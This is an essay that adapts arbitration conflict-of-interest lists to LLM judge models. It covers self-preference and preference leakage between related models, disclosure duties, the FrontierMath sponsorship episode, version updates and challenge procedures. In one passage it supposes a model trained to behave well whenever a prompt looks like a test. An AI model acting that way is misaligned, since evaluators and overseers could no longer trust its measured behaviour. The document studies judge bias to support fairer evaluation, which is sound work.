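| The judge's developer is a party to a dispute, or runs a ranking that includes its own model | 1.1: the arbitrator is a party's employee | Non-waivable red | Mixed: Betley and colleagues found own-company bias in Claude models and a slight reverse bias in Gemini; GPT models showed a bias only when grading labelled answers, on one of two sets of questions |
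| One model is a fine-tuned version of the other | 2.3.7: close family relationship with a party | Waivable red, or non-waivable if the changes are trivial | Indirect support: Li and colleagues found 19.3–22.3% leakage through an intermediate model that had learned from the judge |
| The candidate learned to imitate the judge's answers | 3.1.4: the arbitrator helped a party prepare for hearings in other cases | Waivable red | Supports a stricter list than the item's: 23.6% leakage |
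| The candidate learned from the judge's verdicts on other answers | 3.1.4 | Orange | Supports: 5.2% leakage |
| Same developer, same series | 2.3.6: the arbitrator's employer has a significant commercial relationship with a party | Waivable red | Mixed: 8.9% leakage, and a lift of 3.4–8.4 points in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, but no detectable effect in Shang and colleagues' |
| Same developer, older series | 3.3.2: former colleague or employee | Orange | Weak support: 2.8% leakage |
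| The judge's developer has a rival model in the ranking | 3.3.1: the arbitrator's firm is acting against a party | Orange | Little direct evidence |
| Shared investors or suppliers | 3.4.1 and 4.4.2: shareholdings of different sizes | Orange if material, otherwise green | No direct measurement |
| Shared public training data | 4.3.3: teaching at the same university | Green | Partly undercuts the placement: Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models similar to themselves |

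Read literally, item 1.1 would give the judge a non-waivable conflict whenever a candidate came from the judge's developer, because the developer is a party and the judge is in effect its employee. The table makes an exception where an independent operator picks the judge and fixes its version and prompt. The developer then can't steer the judge towards a result in that contest, and the remaining tie, the models' shared training, varies in strength. The exception is safest when the operator can download the judge, since a developer can still alter a model that runs on the developer's own computers.

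The evidence on models in the same series is stronger than it first appears. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't isolate family preference. Combined with their other average, though, it allows a rough estimate. Let $S$ be the lift a judge gives its own answer and $T$ the lift it gives its relative's answer, both measured against judges from other families. Then

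$$\frac{S+T}{2} = 1.27 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S - \frac{T}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation contains $T/7$ because the relative is one of the seven outside judges in the self-preference measure. Solving the equations gives about 1.39 positions for $S$ and 1.16 for $T$, so a judge gave a relative's answer more than four-fifths of the lift it gave its own. This assumes that both averages weight the judges equally. Also, the Gemini and Qwen pairs had different version numbers, so not every pair was strictly from one series. Still, the result is a good reason not to leave such ties on the orange list.

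For older series, there is little evidence for or against favouritism. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about brain scans, GPT-4o passed 32.7% of a sample of GPT-5.4's answers, while a Gemini judge and a Claude judge each passed 15.4%. GPT-4o may favour its newer relative, or it may be lenient with all models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other, but a test of a single pair of models has almost no statistical power.

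The same paper found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, and its title suggests instead that models prefer model-written text in general. If so, shared public training data gives no model an edge over another, and it belongs on the green list for contests between models but not for contests between a model and a person. The green listing should also not apply if an operator measures strong similarity between a judge and one candidate, whatever the cause.

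The classification of a shared investor should depend on how much of each developer it owns, as in the Guidelines. A fund with small holdings in two publicly traded developers is unlikely to matter, but an investor that controls both makes them affiliates, so the developer rows apply. A common chip supplier belongs on the green list if most developers buy from it, because disclosing this would give the parties no useful information. If the supplier is itself a party to the dispute, its business with the judge's developer may be a significant commercial relationship, which belongs on the waivable red list.

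### Whether the parties should be able to waive inheritance

Leakage through inheritance was nearly as large as leakage from the judge's own answers. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared AlpacaEval, a ranking that used a GPT-4 model as judge, with LMArena, which relies on human votes. The GPT-4 model ranked one position higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and three Vicuna models, which the researchers count as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 positions higher. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just four models.

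The non-waivable list rests on the principle that nobody can be their own judge, so it covers a model judging its own answers but not a teacher model judging its student. The student has different weights and often a different owner, so the teacher is not judging itself, even though the size of the bias alone would put both cases on the same list. A rival might also accept the teacher as judge because no other model reads the language of the documents well.

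A copy of the judge with only trivial changes should count as the same model. Otherwise a developer could briefly fine-tune a copy, rename it and escape the non-waivable list. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each answer is to the judge, and operators could use this measure to identify such copies. If a copy's answers are as predictable to the judge as the judge's own, the operator should treat the two as one model. Researchers would first have to validate a threshold for how close the two must be, and many closed models don't reveal the probabilities needed for the test.

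In a public ranking, the developers could all consent to a conflicted judge, but the patients and hospitals who rely on the result could not. Either kind of red-list relation should therefore keep a judge's verdict on that candidate out of the published score. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which evaluates an AI system for maintaining documentation, already does this. It bases its headline results on three judges from other model families and uses a fourth, from the same family as the system's main model, only as a check.

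That fourth judge did not consistently favour the related system. It marked 279 of the system's assertions correct, compared with the panel's 245, but it also marked 164 incorrect, compared with the panel's 57. In 192 comparisons of usefulness, the judge alone preferred the system 4 times and the panel alone did so 48 times. Excluding the judge may have been unnecessary, but it did little harm because three others were available.

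### Whether a null result should lower the tier

Shang and colleagues detected no own-company effect on safe-or-unsafe labels, and other recent checks on tasks with fairly definite answers had similar results. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Claude judge on two types of question about company projects. Both judges ranked five systems in the same order, and on one type of question the GPT judge gave Claude Code a larger lead over a GPT-based agent than the Claude judge did. *User as Code* (2026) used the same Gemini model to write every system's answers and to judge them, and a Claude judge agreed with it almost perfectly on one of the two benchmarks.

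A judge can still be unfair when it gives only a simple label. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had models mark medical answers as correct or incorrect. Four of five judges passed their own answers more often than judges from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, judges also passed answers from other models in their own family more often than outside judges did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

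These figures are weaker evidence against lowering the tier than they look, because the comparison does not subtract a judge's general leniency. A judge that is too lenient with every model would get a positive score without favouring any of them. Pombal and colleagues' programming tests are better evidence because their baseline was the same judge's errors on unrelated models' programs.

*GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, also reports a result consistent with leniency. On a seven-point scale, a Claude judge scored agents higher than a GPT judge did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. Two judges are too few to tell whether the Claude judge was lenient toward Claude agents or the GPT judge was harsh on them. Either way, the choice of judge would affect the ranking.

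Subjective tasks don't reliably lead judges to favor related models either. In *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), models explained South Asian memes, and the Gemini and Qwen judges showed no sign of inflating related models' scores when researchers compared those scores with human ratings.

A null result should therefore move a tie from waivable red to orange only for the judge version, task and format that the operator tested, and only if the result is precise enough for the decision at hand. In Shang and colleagues' study, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from −1.1 to +4.8 points, and even 4.8 points would not have overturned the main findings. The same interval would be far too wide for ranking AlpacaEval's top ten, where Awuni and colleagues report that neighbours were typically 1.09 points apart. A judge's own answers should stay on the non-waivable list whatever the test finds, since a model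 that passes is still judging itself.

### Objections to borrowing the lists

The test for removing an arbitrator can apply to a judge model even though the model earns nothing from its verdict. Much of the law on arbitrators' conflicts is about money, but Standard 2(c) covers any influence from outside the merits, and GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up almost three places with no payment at stake. The lack of income does matter for some items on the lists. Items 1.4 and 2.3.1 both describe an arbitrator who advises a party, and they differ only in whether the work brings in significant income. To choose between them for a model, the operator would have to look at the developer's income or the measured bias.

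A more serious objection is that relationships are only a proxy for partiality, which an operator can measure directly in a model. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting a judge that picks its own answer 65% of the time instead of 50%. If so few comparisons are enough, the lists might seem pointless.

Small biases are much harder to detect. By the same kind of calculation, it would take about 6,600 comparisons to detect the bias of a judge that picks its own answer 52% of the time, and leading models are often that close. A single legal dispute doesn't provide that many comparisons, and a developer could train a model to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test. The lists are still useful for deciding which pairings to test first and what to assume when testing is impractical. But they should be less binding than they are for people,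 so that a good measurement can move a relation to a stricter or more lenient list, unless it is on the non-waivable list.

One model can also decide thousands of cases. The Guidelines require disclosure when a party has appointed the same arbitrator twice in three years, and a popular judge model would pass that threshold within seconds. The count matters less than who chose the model. If a bank names one model in all its consumer contracts, it should disclose that, even if each borrower sees only one case. Scale is also a reason for stricter lists, because a single model leans the same way each time, whereas the leanings of different arbitrators partly cancel out across many cases.

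Strict lists could leave no model eligible to judge, because only a few companies develop leading models. Human arbitration has a milder version of this problem. *The Impact of the Use of Predictive Justice Tools*, an article about arbitrators' use of software that forecasts outcomes, links the differing standards for bias to the small community from which parties choose arbitrators. For a similar reason, the Guidelines make allowances for maritime and other specialised fields.

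Excluding a strong judge for a slight bias could make a ranking less accurate if the neutral model that replaces it is a weak judge. When Shang and colleagues checked five judges against human labels, accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 74.1%, a gap of 11.1 points, while the own-company effect was at most 2.0 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because random errors affect every candidate and favouritism helps only some.

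An operator can excuse a judge model from comparisons that involve models related to it and keep it for the rest, whereas an arbitrator can't step aside for part of a case. Extra judges are also cheap. The judges in *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, inspected the agents' files and produced 4,806 assessments for $996.99, or about 21 cents each.

The operator should replace an excused judge, not just remove it. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, rescored its candidates without the judge from their own family. That left two of three judges, so a majority required both to agree, and scores fell even for models that had no judge from their family on the panel. One model moved five places, mainly because of this stricter requirement.

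It makes more sense to measure how long a tie should last in model series than in years. Three years can cover several generations of models, and two successive versions can differ sharply, as the older and newer DeepSeek models did in Yang and colleagues' tests of self-preference. A tie through a shared developer could be red for the current series, orange for the previous two and green after that, although the exact number is a guess. Ties through training data shouldn't expire on any schedule, because leakage was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model.

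### A worked example

Suppose a hospital group wants to publish a ranking of five models that answer patients' questions. All the names and results here are invented. Alder enters Alder 4 and a smaller version, Alder 4 Mini. Birch enters Birch 2, which it trained mostly on answers from Cedar 5. Cedar enters an older model, Cedar 3. Fir enters Fir 1, which it trained using Elm 2 to choose between draft answers. The possible judges are Alder 4, Cedar 5 and Elm 2. Elm has no model in the ranking, but one investment fund owns 15% each of Elm and Alder.

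| Candidate | Alder 4 as judge | Cedar 5 as judge | Elm 2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 4 | Non-waivable red: own answers | Orange: rival developer | Orange: shared investor |
| Alder 4 Mini | Waivable red: same series | Orange: rival developer | Orange: shared investor |
| Birch 2 | Orange: rival developer | Waivable red: imitated the judge's answers | Green: shared public data only |
| Cedar 3 | Orange: rival developer | Orange: older series | Green: shared public data only |
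| Fir 1 | Orange: rival developer | Orange: rival developer | Orange: learned from the judge's verdicts |

Alder 4 can't judge the whole contest, even if every developer agrees. Cedar 5 has a red tie to Birch 2, which the developers could waive for themselves but not for the ranking's readers. Elm 2 has three orange ties and no red ones, so the group chooses it and discloses all three ties. The group also has physicians mark a sample of the answers, because a model with few conflicts may still judge medical answers poorly.

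The group removes the candidates' names before judging. It could also hide their prices, as *K-Bench* did because the cost per token can reveal the vendor. Neither step changes the lists, since the writing style can still reveal the vendor.

Elm 2 then gives Fir 1 a win in 54% of its comparisons, three percentage points ahead of the next model. To check whether Elm 2's relation to Fir 1 affected this result, the group reruns Fir 1's four pairings with other judges. Cedar 5 judges the two pairings against Alder's models, and Alder 4 judges those against Birch 2 and Cedar 3, so neither judge has a red-list relation to a model it compares. These judges give Fir 1 a win in only 48% of comparisons. Each percentage is based on 2,000 comparisons, 500 for each pairing, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

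The six-point difference is twice Fir 1's lead. Elm 2 may be biased, but the substitutes come from Fir's rivals and may have marked Fir 1 down. Either way, the lead depends on which models judge, and Elm 2 helped to train Fir 1, which it put first. The group should keep Elm 2 for the other six pairings, have a judge from a developer outside the contest decide Fir 1's four pairings, and wait for those results before naming a winner.

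## What would have to be disclosed, and by whom

The hospital group in the worked example could list every pairing because the example supplied the facts. A real operator would have to collect them from several companies, some of which would rather not share them. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify who must disclose which facts, and what happens if a company withholds them.

### Who knows what

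Arbitration requires disclosure from both the arbitrator and the parties because neither has all the facts. With a judge model, three organisations may each have some of the facts.

The operator knows which version of the judge it used, what prompt it wrote, and who paid for the evaluation. It also publishes the result, so it makes sense for the operator to publish the disclosure too and list any questions a developer refused to answer. An operator with its own model in the ranking also has to answer the questions put to developers.

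The judge's developer knows which earlier models the judge was derived from, which models generated its synthetic training data, and who owns the company. It may also be the only party that knows when the model behind a product name changes.

The candidate's developer knows whether it trained the candidate on the judge's answers or verdicts. The judge's developer often can't find this out, because customers don't have to say why they are buying the judge's answers. A rule that didn't require disclosure from the candidate's developer would therefore miss much preference leakage. The arbitrator in *W Limited v. M SDN BHD* was in a similar position to the judge's developer. He didn't know that M's parent had bought his firm's client, but the parent did.

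The judge model can't be responsible for any of this disclosure, because models report unreliably on their own biases and training. In the tests by Betley and colleagues, models rarely reported that a company's name had influenced their answers. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, asked models whether they recognised particular research proposals, and Gemma 3 claimed recognition that it could not back up 36% of the time. A second model can't reliably check the first model's reports either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judge models' ratings of a model's behaviour tend to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour do not. If a judge model volunteers that its developer is named in the contract under dispute, the operator should follow this up, but the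 operator should not treat the lack of such a disclosure as evidence that no conflict exists.

### What the disclosure would contain

Some researchers already consider conflicts of interest when they choose a judge. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven open-weight models judge countries by the same standard. They described an invented violation of international law, swapped the aggressor and the victim, and compared the two answers. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 to score the differences because of its legal reasoning, and noted that it never scored a model from its own family, since they tested none from Anthropic. They had a second judge, GLM-4.7, rescore everything, hid the countries' names from both judges in a subset, and had two people check 50 pairs of answers.

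*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found only one that combined the verdicts of several judges. Its search also found two papers that avoided judge models altogether, one because models favour their own output.

The table shows a disclosure form filled in for the *Poli-Bias* study. Where a company would have to supply a fact, the entry gives the question the company would have to answer.

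| Item | Who supplies it | Entry for Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Operator | Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's API, with the release date |
| Prompt and settings | Operator | The full judge prompt; temperature 0; both orders, with the scores averaged |
| Ancestry | Both developers | No candidate is an Anthropic model. Does any candidate descend from the same model as Claude? |
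| Sources of synthetic data | Judge's developer | Did any candidate, or a relative of one, write training text for Claude? |
| Use of the judge in training a candidate | Candidates' developers | Did Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba or MiniMax train its model on Claude's answers or verdicts? |
| Financial ties | Operator and both developers | Google, which made the candidate Gemma 4 31B, has invested in Anthropic |
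| Measured bias on this task | Operator | Claude and GLM-4.7 ranked the candidates consistently; hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly |
| Date of last test | Operator | The date of the comparison with GLM-4.7 |

The financial entry matters because Gemma 4 31B did well. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the control countries, but Gemma's gap was the smallest, at 0.50 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. A reader who knows only that the study included no Anthropic models would probably not think of Google's investment in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the investment affected the scores, and the second judge is good evidence that it did not, but readers need to know about the investment to see why that evidence matters.

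Disclosure would have to include the judge's prompts and settings, because they can affect its judgments. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models check answers against regulatory checklists and found that changing the order of the questions could reduce a judge's agreement with the reference labels by up to 25 percentage points.

The form also has to state how the operator handles verdicts that its software can't read. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a model wrapped 211 of 612 verdicts in formatting marks that the researchers' program rejected. An operator could count such verdicts as ties, ask the model again or drop them, and each choice could produce a different ranking.

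In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate before giving a verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points over the first round. But their program had counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and they had not kept the raw outputs, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

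The operator should report measured bias in the same units as the result, because people adjust poorly for a conflict when they know only that it exists. In the hospital example, the operator should disclose that Elm 2 gave Fir 1 six percentage points more wins than the substitute judges did, so that readers can compare that figure with Fir 1's lead. If the operator disclosed only that Elm 2 has a relationship with Fir 1, readers would not know how much to adjust.

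### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Financial ties should be the easiest item to report, because they are set out in a signed contract. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%.

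OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support without explaining who owned the problems or could see the answers.

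In the meantime, readers got the wrong idea. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, quotes a November Ars Technica article saying that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports, citing the same post, that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. The contract only partly explains this, because Epoch AI says it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the organisation had made a mistake, and Epoch has promised to disclose future sponsorship and data access from the outset.

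A company that can read the answers to a test has an advantage over its competitors, and readers needed to know that OpenAI had this advantage when they saw the o3 score. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, which it had verbally agreed not to do.

FrontierMath doesn't depend on a judge model, but the form would cover the tie between its operator, Epoch, and a company whose models Epoch tests. Standard 3(e) of the arbitration guidelines, which requires an arbitrator bound to secrecy to decline, clearly applies. Epoch could have refused to sign the contract without permission to name its sponsor, or waited for that permission before publishing. The rule is reasonable here because the operator chooses its own contracts and can name a sponsor in one sentence.

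### What existing documents already cover

Several current documents cover parts of the form, but none covers all of it. The oldest is the model card, which researchers proposed in 2019 as a standard summary of a model's intended uses, training data and test results. Developers now publish long cards for leading models. But a card describes the model in general, and its developer can't know in advance which candidates the model will judge.

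Usami and colleagues designed a datasheet for language-model judges. One entry, "dark current" (named after the signal a camera sensor produces in the dark), records how often a judge picks a winner between two blank or identical answers. In the researchers' tests, Llama 3.1 8B picked one in 67% of trials, and two larger Qwen2.5 models never did. Other entries record how often a judge follows position instead of content, and the smallest difference in quality it can detect.

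The datasheet is valid only for the prompt that the operator tested. With its original prompt, Qwen2.5-32B picked a winner in 26% of comparisons between equally good answers. A stricter instruction about ties cut this to zero, but the judge then detected only half of the smallest real differences, down from 94%. These results come from three open models and artificial checklists, so they are better evidence for the method than for any judge's quality.

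The datasheet has no field for ancestry or financial ties. A judge could pass every test on it and still favour a model trained on the judge's outputs, because no such model wrote the test answers. The datasheet would therefore fit well under "measured bias", with a further test on the actual candidates' answers.

European law comes closest to requiring disclosure of a model's ancestry. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers with older models on the market have until August 2027. In the synthetic data section of the European Commission's template, developers name the publicly marketed models that generated the data. An operator could look there for a link between a candidate and a judge. But the law requires only a broad summary, not a technically detailed one, and it is less clear whether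 a developer must name a model that only scored drafts.

Standards for outside evaluators deal with money and control. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write one called AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard. It discloses its funding, accepts no payment that depends on the results, and gives developers no control over its assessments. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but not unfavourable findings. These rules would have prevented the worst of the FrontierMath affair. But SecureBio doesn't discuss the grading model in its account, so an evaluator could follow all these practices and still use a judge made by the developer whose model it is testing.

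Guidance from governments mentions the grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside evaluators, recommends using the same grader for every model, comparing its scores with human judgments on a representative sample, and checking it for bias. An evaluator who followed this advice would have most of the information needed for the operator's part of the form, but the developers' parts are harder to fill in.

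### When the training data is secret

Read literally, Standard 3(e) would exclude most leading models from judging, because their developers keep the training data secret and an operator can't assure anyone that it contains nothing relevant. That would leave only the few open models whose training text is published. An operator should prefer one of these for any task it may judge well enough, but for other tasks the rule would replace a possible bias with a weaker judge.

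The rule also assumes that whoever is keeping a secret knows the fact and knows that it matters, as an arbitrator does when their firm is advising a party's parent company. But the developer of a judge model has a huge collection of text and may never have heard of the contest an operator is using the model to judge. A fair equivalent would be a narrower rule that a model should not be the judge if its developer knows of a red-list tie and refuses to disclose it.

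For each pairing, operators need to know whether one model's answers or verdicts helped to train the other, but they don't need the training data itself. A developer can answer yes or no without giving away its methods. However, a yes could be an admission of breach of contract, because leading developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models.

The easiest option is a signed statement from each developer. A false statement could bring legal liability, so a signed one is stronger than a verbal promise like the one about FrontierMath. However, outsiders can't check it. An unqualified denial may also be wrong by accident, because developers collect text from a web full of chatbots' answers. The statement should therefore cover deliberate use of such answers and describe what the company searched before signing. That search would match the arbitrator's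 duty to make reasonable enquiries.

A confidential review would be more reliable. A neutral body would examine both developers' training records and report only whether the pairing belongs on the red, orange or green list, much as a law firm can check for conflicts without publishing its client list. Developers already allow outsiders some access for safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) how its members use outside assessors to confirm some of their claims. Access to training records would go much further. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically work through public APIs and rarely have access to training data.

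Reviewers and developers would each have to keep some information from the other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers need protection from each other. If a reviewer's questions revealed that a model was about to judge a hospital ranking, the model's developer could adjust it first.

The reviewer also has to be independent of the companies it reviews, even though they are the obvious source of its funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund paid for by the leading developers. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator and that companies should hold no seats on its board. A common fund would weaken the reviewer's tie to any one developer, but the reviewer would still depend on the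 industry as a whole. This dependence matters less in a contest between developers than in a dispute between a developer and a customer.

The third option is to infer ancestry from the models' outputs, which needs nobody's cooperation. The classifier in Li and colleagues' leakage experiment could usually identify which of three student models had written a single answer. Given several hundred answers from one model, it would almost never pick the wrong student. But the researchers knew the three teachers in advance and had trained each student on only one of them. A commercial model may have learned from a mixture of teachers, some never released, and a developer could have another model rewrite the training text to remove the teacher's style.

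Similar outputs also don't show how the similarity arose. The candidate may have been trained on the judge's outputs, the judge on the candidate's, or both on a third model's. A conflict rule depends less on the cause, because the operator mainly wants to know whether the judge is biased. But the cause affects what the operator may publish, since a claim that one company copied another's model needs stronger evidence than similar prose.

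The level of certainty required should depend on the verdict's consequences. A binding decision on someone's legal claim justifies a confidential review or an open judge, at least where a developer has a stake in the case. For a public ranking, signed statements and a test of the outputs seem enough. A company that uses a judge privately to compare its own drafts could rely on the test alone.

If a developer doesn't answer a disclosure question, the consequence should fall on that developer. If the judge's developer won't answer, the operator should look for another judge. If a candidate's developer won't answer, the operator should have a substitute judge handle that candidate's comparisons, without giving the developer any say in the choice, and keep the original judge for everyone else. Treating an unanswered question as a yes would give developers a reason to reply, but if that always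 removed the judge, a candidate's developer could stay silent to get rid of a judge it expected to be strict.

When SecureBio removes something from a report, it indicates whether the removal materially affects the conclusions. This practice would help in all of these cases. An operator that has to keep a tie confidential could at least tell readers whether the ranking changes without that judge.

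### Why a new version needs a new disclosure

An arbitrator's duty to disclose continues until the award, because new ties can arise. A judge model can change more abruptly than a person and may keep the same name. The DeepSeek result is the strongest evidence for the conflict rule. In the tests with equally good answers, the newer version showed strong self-preference and the older one very little. A disclosure based on the older version would have been badly wrong about the newer one.

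Updates also change verdicts more generally. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompt. Updating the model replaced 37% of the top 30% of proposals for Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, 39% for Gemma 3 to 4, and 59% for Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. Part of this is noise, since running the same version twice also changes the selection. Zhang and Yang estimate that the updates added 12 to 35 percentage points beyond that noise.

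The Mistral update would have been hard to notice from the judge's reasons. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific assessment of each. It could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, so testing it on those would not have revealed the failure on proposals.

Yang and colleagues, in their study of judge replacement, found less change between commercial releases. They compared successive versions of a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and none of nine comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy. Small updates might still need new disclosure, because equally accurate versions can give different verdicts. If two versions each misjudge a different 150 of 1,000 pairs, both are 85% accurate, but they disagree on 300 pairs. Switching versions could therefore substantially help or hurt a candidate.

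An operator also cannot assume that newer judges are stricter. Qwen became more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's proposals. A uniform shift like this is harmless if one version scores every candidate, but unfair if a leaderboard keeps old scores and uses the new version to grade only the latest entrants. In the Kleros experiment, a change of version eliminated most of the consumers' wins, which shows how the same problem could affect legal disputes.

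Operators can't always tell when a model has been updated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay markers and found that severity shifted in all five. Of two successive updates to Claude Sonnet, one raised a standard measure of agreement and the other lowered it. The study accessed the models through a hosting platform where a name can point to a different model from one day to the next, and the software around the model can also change. The operator should therefore use a dated version where one exists, and the developer should announce any change to the model behind a name.

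A new disclosure can rest on a small test. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on sample items before a new version of a judge scores anything important. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the operator can correct for the shift. If the order of the items has changed, the operator has to score everything again or keep the old judge. If most items get the same score, the operator should not use the new version. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the check gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of commercial models.

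That check tests only reliability, so the operator also has to repeat its test for bias, which takes about 114 comparisons if the bias is strong. At 21 cents per assessment, the price in the *K-Bench* evaluation, both tests together would cost about $65.

A changed prompt should trigger the same tests, since a small rewording can also alter a judge's scores. When Zhang and Yang rephrased the instructions to the new Mistral model without changing their meaning, its scores spread out again, though less widely than its predecessor's.

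In a dispute where the decision is binding, the operator should use the same model version and prompt from the first submission to the decision. If the developer retires that version midway, the parties should receive a new disclosure about the replacement before it reads any of their evidence.

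## How a judge model could be challenged and replaced

If the disclosure form shows a connection between the judge model and one of the candidates, the other developers need a way to object, and someone has to rule on the objection. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast computer systems train and run AI models, already lets companies object to one another's entries. It needs no judge model because it measures speed, but its rules still have to specify who may object, by when, and who decides.

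Companies file objections in the week after they submit their results. A review committee rules on the objections in the second week, and the third week is for corrections. If the committee can't reach a consensus, the companies vote, even on objections to their own entries. The rules call this a "balance of interests" and don't bar members with conflicts of interest from voting.

### A procedure for judge models

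| Question | UNCITRAL | MLPerf | Proposal for judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object? | The parties; one that helped appoint the arbitrator may use only grounds it learned of later | Companies with an entry | The parties to a dispute or the developers in a ranking; readers may request a review |
| By when? | 15 days after learning of the appointment or the problem | The first week after submission | 15 days after the disclosure, for a relationship; 15 days after the test data come out, for measured bias |
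| Who rules? | The tribunal, then a court | The committee, or the companies by vote | A neutral reviewer |
| What happens next? | The parties appoint a replacement | The company corrects its entry | A replacement regrades the affected comparisons |
| Does the ruling bind later cases? | It concerns one appointment | No, but the committee can change the rules | A finding of bias does, for the same model version, prompt and task |

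Readers of a ranking need a way to challenge the judge model because the developers being ranked can't waive a conflict of interest on their behalf. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends accessible ways to contest AI-backed decisions, impartial review, a duty to answer substantial points, and a public register of appeals and their outcomes. With these measures, a hospital that doubts a ranking could request a review and get a public answer without becoming a party to the dispute.

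Parties should object to a judge model's relationship with another party before the verdicts are issued. MLPerf sends every company a summary of the results half an hour after the submission deadline, so companies already know who won when they object. It is hard to object to errors in an entry any earlier, but a party that already knows about a relationship has no good reason to wait. Waiting is also risky in disputes because, as David Horton told Bloomberg Government, US courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or misconduct.

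The judge model can't review a challenge to itself, because models' reports of their own biases are unreliable. An operator with its own candidate can't review the challenge either. A vote among rivals, as in MLPerf, is defensible when there are many of them and their interests partly offset each other. But with two developers, every disputed vote would be a tie, and with five, three that had trained on the judge's answers could outvote the other two.

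A replacement judge can regrade stored answers within hours, but verdicts already used to train another model are much harder to undo. If the developer won't retrain that model, it should at least disclose in later rankings that the model was trained on the replaced judge's verdicts.

An arbitrator's removal from one case is weak evidence of bias in the next, where the parties are different. But a judge model has the same bias in every similar case, so a finding of bias should apply to later cases until someone tests a new version. A failed challenge shouldn't bind anyone else, because the first challenger may have used too small a sample. The UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules (2021), which parties can adopt by contract, require the challenger to send its reasons to the other parties and the arbitrator. With a judge model, the notice should go to the developer, which could lose business in thousands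 of cases and deserves a chance to reply.

### What the objecting party has to show

An objection to a judge model's relationships depends on documents. If they establish a red-list tie that the parties haven't validly waived, the judge must be removed, even if no one has measured a bias. An objection to measured bias requires a test but no tie, so it would cover a judge that favours a candidate only because the two models behave alike.

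Objections based on orange-list ties are harder to decide, because a disclosed tie creates no presumption in favour of removal. An arbitrator must step down if a reasonable outsider would see a likelihood of influence, so requiring statistical proof of bias would be too strict. A fair compromise would be to uphold the objection if the best estimate of the bias exceeds a set limit, even if the sample is too small to rule out chance. Without a known tie, the objecting party should have to show that chance is an unlikely explanation for the measured bias.

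### Testing for justifiable doubts

The test uses the same column comparison as the test for family preference. The operator has the related judge and at least one unrelated judge compare the same answers from the candidate with the same answers from its opponents, then compares the candidate's win rates under the different judges. Using several unrelated judges is safer, because a single unrelated judge may have its own bias against the candidate.

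With single scores, the operator also has to subtract general leniency. Suppose the related judge gives the candidate 8.0 and the other candidates 7.0 on average, while the unrelated judge gives them 7.2 and 6.8. The related judge scores the candidate 0.8 points higher than the unrelated judge does, but it also scores the others 0.2 points higher, which leaves 0.6 points of possible favouritism.

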